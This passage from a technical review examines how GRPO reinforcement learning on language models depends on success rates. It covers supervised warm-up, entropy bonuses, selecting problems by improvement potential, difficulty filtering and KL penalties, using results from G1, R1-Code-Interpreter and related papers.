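The damage also grows with the length of an answer. *TRE* (2026) describes how an entropy bonus shifts probability to invalid tokens, and a single error can ruin the rest of a chain of reasoning. If such tokens get 0.1% of the probability at each step, a 1,000-token answer avoids them all only 37% of the time.

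Later work with GRPO-style training and larger models found similar problems. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training was very sensitive to the strength of the entropy bonus. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a coefficient of 0.001 was safe, but 0.005 made the model's choices far too random.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found that adding an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO helped very little, and attributed this to the large vocabulary and the rarity of good answers. In an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only a few were.

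Shen's entropy bonus rewards variety only among the tokens to which the model already assigns the highest probability, and its strength changes during training. It consistently beat the alternatives on mathematics benchmarks, which qualifies the 2023 result by showing that entropy bonuses can be useful. But it is unlikely to replace warm-up on the hardest prompts, because a correct answer may need a token outside that set, and the bonus does nothing directly to make such a token more likely.

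### From graded rewards to GRPO

The 2023 results don't transfer to GRPO unchanged, because GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, the same quantity the theorem is about. Suppose half the answers to a NarrativeQA question score 0.10 and the other half 0.11. Under the theorem, the expected gradient is tiny. But GRPO would give these answers the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so a trivial difference in wording could produce a full-sized update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in this way, and that the effect grows as the reward variance falls.

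With binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can't enlarge trivial differences, because right and wrong answers are always a full point apart. Small groups also lose most of the benefit of this division on hard prompts, so the 2023 estimate of order 1/p is still a fair guide at common group sizes.

The original theorem also covers only the gradient at a single moment, which could in principle grow quickly once training starts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out for policy-gradient training with exact gradients. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

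(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers all the training prompts at the start. If every prompt had the same small p, cutting p to a tenth would at least double this minimum time. That is much weaker than the tenfold increase in the linear model, but it holds for language models in general. Because it depends on the average, it also leaves room for easier prompts to speed up progress on hard ones.

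The same researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with six reward models. The reward's initial variance correlated at 0.98 with its increase during the first pass through the data. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores, and Pythia improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Further experiments used GRPO, but all these rewards were also graded rather than right-or-wrong.

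The finding that 1% of the examples is enough may be the hardest to generalise. T5-base had little experience following instructions, and on NarrativeQA it often failed because it continued the story instead of answering the question. A few examples can probably correct that. A modern model that already answers questions has less to gain from them, and a model that can't carry out the required procedure, like Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the hard star graphs, may need many more.

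## Warm-up before group-relative training: graph problems in G1

Razin and colleagues' warm-up experiments used PPO, small older models and mostly graded rewards. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with GRPO and newer models that could already follow instructions. They used problems about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by connections. Their dataset, Erdős, has 50 tasks, from counting a graph's nodes to finding a route that visits every node exactly once. Each task has 2,000 training questions and 100 test questions, and software computes the right answer or checks the one the model gives.

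G1 sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty, partly by how well existing models did on them. On the seven tasks in the hardest level, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 9 of 700 test questions correctly (1.3%). Groups for such tasks often contained only wrong answers, so G1 adds a warm-up.

### How the warm-up works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers picked 100 training questions from each task.
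2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each question.
3. A checker marked the final answers, and the researchers kept only the solutions that passed. Where a task had too few, they sampled more.
4. They fine-tuned the small model on the accepted solutions, about 4,500 in all, or 90 per task. At their settings this took roughly 140 updates.
5. They ran GRPO for 300 steps on the whole training set, with five rollouts per question.

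The accepted solutions probably don't represent the hard tasks well. Even Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, scores only 8.2% on the hardest level. If the 32-billion-parameter model had an 8.2% chance of solving each of those questions on each attempt, eight attempts would produce no correct solution for about half of them. The questions it does solve are probably the easier ones. The checker also tests only the final answer, so some accepted solutions may contain faulty reasoning.

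For comparison, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same small models on questions paired with only the final answers. A program can generate any number of such pairs, so this run used 98,700 examples, about 22 times as many as the warm-up. These examples train the model to answer immediately, without showing it how to work out the answer. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models without first training them with GRPO.

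### Results by difficulty

The table gives accuracy on the test questions, in percent.

| Model and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 45.7 | 30.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 22.7 |
| 3B, bare answers | 74.4 | 75.3 | 43.7 | 14.4 | 53.8 |
| 3B, warm-up only | 65.6 | 67.6 | 29.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 |
| 3B, warm-up then GRPO | 94.9 | 84.6 | 41.3 | 7.6 | 59.8 |
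| 7B, untrained | 57.4 | 42.6 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 32.1 |
| 7B, bare answers | 73.6 | 75.9 | 39.1 | 10.7 | 51.8 |
| 7B, warm-up only | 72.6 | 75.7 | 38.5 | 11.0 | 51.3 |
| 7B, warm-up then GRPO | 95.1 | 88.9 | 50.4 | 23.6 | 66.2 |

After training with GRPO alone, the 3B model averaged 50.1%, almost 10 points lower than with warm-up first. The relative benefit of warm-up grew with difficulty. For the 7B model, GRPO alone did slightly better on the easy tasks, at 96.9%, but on the hardest tasks it reached only 13.7%, compared with 23.6% after warm-up.

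The 7B scores for warm-up alone may be wrong. Task by task, they follow the bare-answer scores very closely, even on tasks where worked solutions should make a difference. When calculating a network's density, for example, the 7B model fell from 38% to 12% after training on bare answers and to 15% after warm-up. The 3B model fell from 33% to 17% with bare answers but rose to 38% with warm-up. The 7B warm-up scores could have come from a second model trained on bare answers.

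Warm-up also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary mathematics. The 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.0% to 75.4%. GRPO then raised it to 79.3%, although the training questions were all about graphs.

### Did GRPO learn better after warm-up?

The formula for mixed groups predicts roughly this pattern. The next table shows the share of groups of five that would be mixed if the 3B model's success rate on each question equaled its average for that question's level.

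| Level | Before warm-up | After warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 87% |
| Medium | 83% | 85% |
| Hard | 39% | 82% |
| Hardest | 6% | 21% |

On the easy and medium tasks, GRPO had plenty of mixed groups from the start. Warm-up could double the share of mixed groups on the hard tasks and more than triple it on the hardest. The true shares were lower, because success rates vary within each level. Guo and colleagues don't report how many groups were unanimous before or after warm-up.

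The scores give less support to the idea that warm-up made GRPO more effective. GRPO added 27.4 points to the untrained 3B model and 16.2 to the warmed-up one. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already does well on easy tasks has less to gain there. Still, warm-up raised the starting score by about 21 points and the final score by only 10. On the hardest tasks, GRPO added 10.4 points to the untrained 7B model and 12.6 to the warmed-up one, but that comparison depends on the doubtful 7B row.

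### Do easy tasks crowd out hard ones?

On the hardest tasks, the 3B model trained on bare answers scored 14.4%, almost twice the score of the one trained with warm-up and GRPO. The bare-answer model had far more examples, and supervised training can raise the probability of a correct answer even if the model would almost never sample it.

Guo and colleagues explain why warm-up is needed using isomorphic mapping, the task of matching the nodes of one network to those of another with the same structure. The 3B model scored 0% on it before warm-up, 0% after warm-up and 1% after GRPO. Training on answers alone raised the score to 10%. This training didn't help with counting connections, where the model needs to write out its working. It left the 3B model's score unchanged at 31%, whereas warm-up and GRPO raised the score to 96%.

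The researchers suspected that easy tasks were also limiting improvement on hard ones. Correct answers are much more common on easy tasks, so the model can raise its total reward fastest by improving on those, and clipping and the KL penalty limit how much it can change. To test this, they ran GRPO on only the two harder levels, starting again from the warmed-up 3B model. It scored 48.5% on the hard tasks and 17.4% on the hardest, higher than with either the full mixture or the bare answers.

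Both GRPO runs started from the same model, with 4.6% accuracy on the hardest tasks, so initial accuracy can't explain why the run on the full mixture ended at 7.6% and the hard-only run at 17.4%. Competition from easy tasks could explain the gap, but the hard-only run also sampled 16 rollouts per question instead of five, halved the KL penalty and doubled the maximum context length. At a success rate of 4.6%, a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 21% for a group of five. Larger groups alone could therefore account for much of the gain. A run on the full mixture with groups of 16 would have helped separate the two explanations.

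A second experiment kept all the tasks but multiplied the rewards by 0.2 for easy tasks, 0.4 for medium, 0.6 for hard and 0.8 for the hardest. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from 7.6% to 11.7%, and accuracy on the easy tasks didn't fall. But the weights should have had no effect under the paper's formula, because all five answers in a group belong to the same task, and multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

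The researchers may have applied the weights to the advantages instead. If they didn't, the 4.1-point improvement came from ordinary variation between training runs, and the 3.0 points that GRPO added after warm-up on this level could also be due to chance. Qu and colleagues' experiment with one easy and one hard problem is more direct evidence for competition.

The hard-only model also scored 69.4% on easy tasks and 70.6% on medium ones, without practising either during GRPO. Warm-up alone had already reached 65.6% and 67.6%, and the hard-only training added 3.8 and 3.0 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that learning hard tasks gave the model skills it could use on simpler ones. They base this on a comparison with the untrained model, which scored 45.7% and 30.2%, so most of the improvement they cite came from warm-up.

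### Methods and formats that come with the solutions

What a model learns during warm-up raises its success rate, and may also help directly, whether or not there are more mixed groups. In G1, the worked solutions came from a model about ten times as large, so the smaller model could have learned the larger one's methods from them.

G1 examines how the 3B model finds the shortest path between two nodes. The untrained model sometimes tried Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps a running list of distances, and was least accurate when it did. After GRPO alone, the model mostly checked neighbouring nodes and adjusted the path as it went. After warm-up and GRPO, it mostly used breadth-first search, which explores every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on. Accuracy on this task rose from 19% to 51% with warm-up and then to 62% with GRPO, so most of the improvement came before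 GRPO began. The model probably learned breadth-first search from the larger model's solutions, although the paper doesn't report how often they used it.

A model can also become more accurate by learning to present its answers correctly. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, followed supervised training on a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Format errors had stopped falling by checkpoint 50, but accuracy on a version of the game with different card values kept rising up to checkpoint 140, which the researchers attribute to better arithmetic. A very short warm-up may therefore teach little besides format, while a longer one may teach the task itself, though an even longer one can do damage. Guo and colleagues don't separate format errors from wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much of each their warm-up fixed.

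In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) warmed up a model without using a larger one. They had the model solve the parts of a harder problem, joined its answers and trained it on the result. They found that a short warm-up of this kind can get reinforcement learning started on tasks that combine skills the model already has, particularly when it rarely samples a correct answer. This is better evidence than G1 that reinforcement learning needs some initial successes, because the model already had the component skills. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the success rate, because the researchers supplied the rule for joining the parts, and the warm-up may also have taught the model how to chain them.

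How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on more than its success rate after warm-up. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared supervised warm-up with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides its choice of tokens. The two methods reached similar scores, but reinforcement learning then improved the distilled models substantially more, for all three base models. The supervised models had much lower entropy, so their rollouts were probably more alike. The rewards came from grading answers against a rubric, though, so the gap might differ with right-or-wrong rewards.

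Higher reward during training doesn't guarantee a better model either. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), Nemotron 3 Nano 4B first learned from an expert model's solutions and then trained with GRPO for 300 steps. It received more reward during training than it did without this warm-up, but did no better on new tasks. The paper suggests that the model had picked up patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then reinforced. In G1, warm-up did help on new questions, at least on the kinds the model had trained on.

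### Partial credit and uneven tasks

G1 gave partial credit on some problems. When the answer was a set of nodes, the reward was the number of nodes in both the model's set and the correct one, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the correct answer is nodes 1, 2, 6 and 7, the answer "1, 2, 6" scores 3/4 and "1, 2, 5" scores 2/5. A group with no fully correct answer can therefore still produce an update.

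This could matter a lot on the hardest level. Five of its seven tasks require a number, a route or a mapping, which the reward rules score as either right or wrong. The other two, minimum vertex cover and maximal independent set, require a set of nodes. The 3B model answered 10 of the 200 questions on these two tasks correctly after warm-up, and about 34 after GRPO. GRPO didn't improve its combined accuracy on the other five tasks. The paper doesn't specify whether the two set tasks gave partial credit or accepted any valid set. Either way, the rise in accuracy on this level from 4.6% to 7.6% doesn't show that GRPO had begun to help with the hardest tasks in general.

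G1's warm-up used about the same number of examples for every task, including those the model could already do. Newer projects tailor the warm-up more to individual questions. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, samples 16 answers to each training question to find the questions the model always gets wrong. It then obtains worked solutions for those questions and uses the model's own correct solutions for easier ones. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on planning and optimisation problems, had a warm-up of only 25 updates before GRPO, using 1,410 checked solutions. Of these, 405 were for a group of problems on which the base model had scored zero.

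### Starting without warm-up

A model that already gets some answers right may not need a warm-up. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known case, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME without one. If it had started with a 15.6% success rate on every training question, 93% of its groups of 16 would have contained both right and wrong answers. This is a rough estimate, since the AIME wasn't the training set. The training also rewarded the correct format as much as a correct answer, so a group with only wrong answers could sometimes produce an update, but only towards the right format.

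DeepSeek later added a warm-up when training DeepSeek-R1, using thousands of examples that showed a more conversational way of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The warm-up was meant to fix these problems, not a shortage of correct answers.

Much smaller models can also improve from a low initial success rate. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics with groups of eight answers and no warm-up. Its accuracy on the training questions was 7.1% at the first step, 41.3% at step 50 and between 50% and 54% after about 150 steps. At 7.1% accuracy, at most 45% of groups, on average, could have contained both right and wrong answers. But each step covered 128 questions, so even a much lower share would have given the model several such groups to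 learn from.

Some of the early rise in accuracy came from better formatting. The share of rollouts with no valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. But a rough calculation suggests that format wasn't the main cause. Among rollouts with a valid answer, about 12% were correct at the start and 52% at the end. If the model had only learned to finish its answers, its accuracy would have risen from 7.1% to about 12%.

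The base model could already solve many problems of this kind, though not reliably. On 120 AIME problems it was right 10% of the time, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved 61.6% of them at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Making the base model begin its answers with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from GRPO. Worked solutions from a stronger model might have sped up training, but GRPO could find enough correct answers without them.

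Skipping warm-up can hurt a model in ways that don't show up in its mathematics scores. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 400 steps without warm-up, its average on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.7% to 12.3%, but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, fell from 33.9% to 15.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required format.

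## Warm-up followed by choosing half-solved problems: R1-Code-Interpreter

Warm-up raises success rates, but it can leave them very uneven. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve problems by mixing written reasoning with Python code. After warm-up, the models averaged more than 50% on the training tasks, but ordinary GRPO then added only 3.4 percentage points. When the researchers started GRPO with the questions that the model got right about half the time, it added 9.3 points.

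### What warm-up left undone

The 144 tasks cover logic, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and planning. In one, for example, the model has to find the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks, and in another it has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can write a script, read its output and continue reasoning, using up to eight scripts per answer. Chen and colleagues trained on 107 tasks and tested on the other 37.

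For the warm-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated several solutions per task, and the researchers kept at most 70 correct ones for each, about 6,500 in all. They varied the instructions so that the examples included plain reasoning, code, and switches between the two. They then ran GRPO on different questions, with five rollouts per question and a KL penalty of 0.001.

The table gives average accuracy on the 37 test tasks, in percent.

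| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Warm-up only | 48.0 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO on all questions | 51.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO in stages by difficulty | 53.4 | 62.7 | 66.4 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO in stages by improvement potential | 58.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement came from warm-up, but GRPO took the 14B model slightly past GPT-4o, which had written the model's examples and scored 70.9% with its own code interpreter. The gains of 3.4 and 9.3 points are averages over the three models and over both training and test tasks.

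Ordinary GRPO gained little even though the 14B model averaged 60.6% on the training tasks after warm-up. Its accuracy varied widely between tasks. Many stayed below 10% during GRPO, often at 0, while the model already did well on others. If every question had a 60.6% success rate, 91% of groups of five would contain both right and wrong answers.

### From one task to 107

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, with 50 questions from each. Training on a single task raised accuracy by up to 27.4 points, but training on all 107 raised the average by only 3.3. They attribute the smaller gain to the variety of the tasks and a shortage of questions that produce a useful signal.

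The shortage can explain only part of this. A question's chance of producing a mixed group depends on its success rate and the group size, not on how many other tasks are in the training set. The average gain would still fall if the model could learn the single task but many of the others were too hard for it to learn. There are other possible reasons for the smaller gain. If the runs had the same number of steps, the model practised each question about 107 times as often in the single-task run. Updates from different tasks can also interfere with each other, as Qu and colleagues found with one easy and one hard problem.

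### Ordering by improvement potential

Chen and colleagues' remedy starts from the variance of a binary reward, p(1 − p), which limits the size of the update. They define a question's improvement potential as

4p(1 − p)

so that it runs from 0, for a question the model always or never solves, to 1, for one it solves half the time. Their derivation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but that doesn't affect the order, because √(p(1 − p)) ranks questions the same way.

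R1-Code-Interpreter estimated p by having the warmed-up model answer each question 20 times, five times in each of four set-ups. One set-up allowed only written reasoning, one asked for code as the answer, one let the model choose, and one had a second copy of the model guide the choice. The paper then sorted the questions by potential and split them into quarters. Training began with the top quarter and added another every 150 steps.

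The cut-offs in the paper translate into success rates as follows. The last column treats the estimated rates as exact.

| Stage at which questions join | Improvement potential | Correct answers out of 20 | Mixed groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64–1.00 | 4 to 16 | 67–94% |
| 2 | 0.48–0.64 | 3, 4, 16 or 17 | 56–67% |
| 3 | 0.32–0.48 | 2 or 18 | 41% |
| 4 | 0–0.32 | 0, 1, 19 or 20 | 0–23% |

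The first stage therefore covers success rates from 0.2 to 0.8, the same range that *DRIFT* recommends for groups of eight. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first two stages, and adding the last quarter helped little.

Training in stages doesn't by itself explain the gain. When the researchers sorted questions by difficulty instead of potential, GRPO added an average of 5.2 points rather than 9.3. An easy-to-hard order would begin with questions the model nearly always solves, which produce few mixed groups. The researchers also trained on equally large sets of questions from different ranges of potential, and the highest range gave the best scores on tasks from a separate benchmark.

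The table also casts some doubt on the explanation for ordinary GRPO's poor result. Averaged over the four quarters, between 41% and 56% of groups would be mixed, so a run on all the questions should have had plenty of useful groups. The true share could be lower because of how the researchers estimated p. Suppose the model always solves a question in two of the set-ups and never in the other two. Its pooled success rate is 0.5 and its potential is 1. But GRPO samples every rollout with the same instructions, so a model that always chose the failing approach would produce only unanimous groups. A high potential can mean that the model needs to learn which approach to use, and GRPO can teach that only if the model tries both.

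Because success rates change during training, the researchers tried sorting the questions again before each stage. This made learning faster at first, but results in later stages were about the same as with the original order. Sorting again and training on one quarter of the questions at a time, without keeping the earlier ones, did worse. After the four stages, they tried a second round with newly estimated potentials. In its first stage, training reward rose while test accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small set of questions.

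### Selection without warm-up

The same staged training barely improved the 14B model when Chen and colleagues skipped the warm-up. They suggest that a weaker model has too few useful questions to learn from. This is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's 35.9% average on the training tasks, since the researchers had again arranged the questions by improvement potential. In G1, by contrast, GRPO alone added 27 points to a 3B model that started at 22.7%.

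One possible reason is that the run without warm-up used potentials estimated with a different model. The paper describes estimating them with the warmed-up model and doesn't specify whether the run without warm-up got its own estimates. If it didn't, many of the questions chosen as half-solved could have been much harder for the untrained model.

Warm-up may also have taught the model behavior that GRPO was unlikely to find, such as checking a script's output and trying a better algorithm when the first one times out. The untrained 14B model was less accurate on the training tasks with the interpreter (35.9%) than with written reasoning alone (40.8%). Reinforcing its occasional successes might only have made it better at simple approaches. Based on its initial accuracy, we would have expected a much better result.

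### Does the KL penalty take over?

Chen and colleagues argue that when most questions are too easy or too hard, the KL penalty governs the update and pulls the model back towards the reference model. This can happen only if the penalty has a weight above zero and the model has already moved away from its reference.

The penalty's formula, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, compares the probabilities that the two models give to each sampled token. Differentiating it and averaging over tokens sampled from the current model gives a simple result. The penalty changes a token's logit, the number from which the model calculates the token's probability, in proportion to

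β × (π_ref − π)

where π_ref is the token's probability under the reference model and π its probability under the current one. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) identifies this as the gradient of a KL divergence with the two models swapped. The effect is like very gentle supervised training on the reference model's own answers.

The penalty exerts no pull when the two models are identical, which is why it did nothing on the hard star graphs. Once the model has moved, the penalty does pull on it, but only slightly at β = 0.001. In the one-weight logistic model, GRPO with groups of five pushes the weight up at a rate of about 2p when the success rate p is small. The penalty pulls it down at β(p − p_ref), which is always less than 0.001p. Because both rates shrink with p, the reward's push is at least 2,000 times stronger on average, however low the success rate. As p approaches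 1, the pull doesn't shrink, but it balances the reward only when p is above 99.9%.

In a language model, the penalty applies to every token of every answer, so on questions with unanimous groups it can partly undo what the model learned from other questions. If nearly all groups are unanimous for many steps, an optimizer such as AdamW can also turn the small remaining gradient into steps of ordinary size. Even so, the missing reward signal is enough to explain a plateau, and at this strength the penalty probably adds little.

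Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, nothing else drives the updates when the reward signal vanishes. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty in *Learning on the Job*, where they trained models on questions related to a particular test, because the models didn't need to stay close to their starting point.

A KL penalty can also help when rewards are rare. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with a reward only at the end, and GRPO's error rose during training unless it used a KL penalty. That penalty measured the distance from the model that had just sampled the answers, not from a fixed reference, so it kept each update small without pulling the model back to its starting point.

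### Small rewards that break ties

The variance argument also depends on rewards being only 0 or 1. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, a correct answer earned 1, but the model also gained 0.1 if all its responses had the right format, lost 0.1 if they didn't, and lost 0.1 if it took more than six turns.

Suppose all five answers are wrong and one of them also has a format error. The four well-formatted answers each get a reward of 0.1, and the other gets −0.1. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the four have an advantage of +0.5 and the other has −2. A group with four correct answers and one wrong one would get the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages in the all-wrong group would be only +0.04 and −0.16.

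Such an update doesn't teach the model to solve the problem, just as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's format reward doesn't. Ties in all-correct groups can break in the same way. The format bonus cancels out once every answer earns it, and the models may have been close to that point after training on 6,500 well-formatted examples.

### Filtering questions during training

Chen and colleagues sorted their questions before training, whereas Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty at every step in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They first warmed up Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. During GRPO, the model answered each question 16 times, and the update used the question only if the share of correct answers fell within set limits. The system kept sampling until 16 questions met those limits.

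The table gives the 3B model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Share of correct answers required | Average score |
|---|---|
| Warm-up only, no GRPO | 20.2 |
| No limits | 26.3 |
| Above 0 | 24.9 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 28.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

(The paper prints 27.3 for the fourth row, but the five scores there average 28.1.)

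Removing every group whose answers were all right or all wrong, as dynamic sampling does, produced about half of the best improvement over ordinary GRPO. The rest came from also removing groups with only a few right or a few wrong answers. For a 7B model, limits of 0.3 and 0.7 raised the score from 39.6 to 41.8.

These differences are fairly small for such noisy tests, and a difference of a point or so could easily be chance. The 3B model's AIME scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, so one extra correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.7. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered the average by 1.4 points, although those groups provide almost no learning signal under this reward. The steady rise as the limits tighten from both sides is better evidence than any single row.

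Tight limits also waste computation. With 16 answers, a share between 0.4 and 0.6 means that seven, eight or nine answers are correct. A question with a true success rate of exactly 0.5 misses that range 45% of the time, compared with 8% for a range of 0.3 to 0.7. With the tightest limits, the model passed ordinary GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many steps, but filling each batch took many more rollouts, and training took longer overall.

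Bae and colleagues justify the filter with the bound that Liu and colleagues later built on. It states that the KL divergence between the starting model and the best policy under a penalty β is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). The proof drops negative terms, and the bound fails at ordinary settings. With β = 0.04 and p = 0.5, it requires a divergence of at least 78, but the exact value,

ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

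is 11.8. At p = 0.04 the exact value is higher, about 20.8, so with a weak penalty this measure doesn't favour half-solved questions at all. The argument from the size of GRPO's gradient doesn't depend on this bound and still stands.

Filtering questions once, before training, worked less well. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8 and the warmed-up model used to estimate difficulty, the score was 26.3, no better than without a filter. With a stronger model used instead, it was 28.4. A filter applied once permanently removes questions, including some that would have become useful later, whereas Chen and colleagues' fixed order eventually included every question. This difference may explain why they found that a fixed order did about as well as repeated sorting.

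### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Online filtering has to generate answers before it can reject them. Mahrooghi and colleagues' method, Goldilocks, avoids this with the second model described earlier, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that predicts the spread of a question's rewards from its text. It usually picks the most promising of eight random questions, but one time in five it chooses at random to get feedback on questions it may have underrated.

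On the dataset of 3 million problems, Goldilocks reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps, depending on the model. Over four random seeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 44.5% accuracy with Goldilocks and 40.3% without, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 points.

Mahrooghi and colleagues also explain why predicting the success rate itself can work badly. Suppose the predictor can't tell two kinds of question apart, one with a success rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.9. It predicts 0.5 for both, which looks ideal. In general, the average reward variance of such questions is

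μ(1 − μ) − τ²

where μ is their average success rate and τ² is the variance of their success rates. Here that is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, about a third of what the prediction suggests. In their experiments, the method that aimed for a success rate of 0.5 did keep the average reward closer to 0.5, but it also produced more unanimous groups than Goldilocks. The same formula applies to Chen and colleagues' pooled estimates, with the four set-ups in place of the two kinds of question.

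Prediction is most useful when the model rarely sees the same question twice. On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems, a method that recorded past results for each question raised Qwen2.5-7B to 38.9%, compared with 36.0% for Goldilocks and 33.6% for ordinary GRPO. Goldilocks did better than that method on the other four models.

### What selection can't supply

Choosing questions needs no example solutions, only a checker and some way to estimate success rates. It also filters out both questions that are too hard for the model and questions it already answers correctly every time. Warm-up doesn't remove the second kind, and it creates more of them. Online selection can adjust as the model improves, whereas warm-up happens once.

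The best success rate may also change during training rather than stay at 0.5. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, giving more weight to either easier or harder questions. Favouring easier questions produced the fastest early progress, but favouring harder ones worked better later. Favouring harder questions also gave the highest scores on the 2025 AIME, while favouring easier ones was slightly ahead on less difficult benchmarks.

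But selection only helps a model learn from questions it already solves some of the time. If the model never solves a certain kind of question, every selection method here ranks those questions last, and they become useful only if training on other questions happens to help the model solve them. Warm-up can make correct answers to those questions more likely if a person or a stronger model can supply solutions. GPT-4o averaged only 67% on the training tasks even with its code interpreter, so it probably supplied few solutions to the hardest ones. After warm-up and all four stages of GRPO, some tasks in *R1-Code-Interpreter* still had scores at or near zero.

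## When warm-up goes too far: two coding models

G1's short warm-up raised both initial accuracy and final results. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) tested whether a longer warm-up helps more, changing only its length in two coding models. For one of them, a longer warm-up gave higher initial accuracy but a much worse result after GRPO.

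### The same GRPO run from nine starting points

The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the warm-up examples, which were worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems. The researchers saved Qwen after 1.0, 1.9, 2.9, 3.8 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the examples) and DeepSeek at four of those five points. They then trained every saved version, or checkpoint, with GRPO for 400 steps, and repeated this with three random seeds.

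GRPO used new problems, groups of eight, no KL penalty and a binary reward for passing all of a problem's tests. To avoid problems that were too easy or too hard, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each one from a mid-length checkpoint and kept those with 1 to 14 correct answers. Every 50 steps, they tested the model on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks, sampling 20 answers per problem.

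The table gives averages over the seeds. Peak pass@10 is the best result from the tests during GRPO.

| Model | Warm-up epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
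| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the checkpoint with the highest initial accuracy did worst in every seed. For DeepSeek, the length of the warm-up made almost no difference. Its initial accuracy levelled off at 0.41 to 0.43, even with the warm-up extended to 9.6 epochs, so these examples may never have overtrained it.

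Since only the warm-up differed, the Qwen results are good evidence that extra warm-up made GRPO less effective. They don't show why.

### How repetition lowers entropy

In supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of an example answer is highest only when the model is certain of every token, even if another token would have worked equally well. One pass through the examples shifts some probability towards their wording, and repeated passes keep taking probability away from the alternatives.

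Aphale and Liu measured entropy in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 94% and 6% has an entropy of 0.227 nats. At 0.120 nats, the probabilities are about 97.4% and 2.6%.

However, they measured this only at the point where the answer begins, without generating any answers. A model can put almost all its probability on one way to begin and still write many different programs.

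### Where most groups become unanimous

Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen results with a threshold, the success rate below which most groups are unanimous. For groups of eight, it solves

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸ = 0.5

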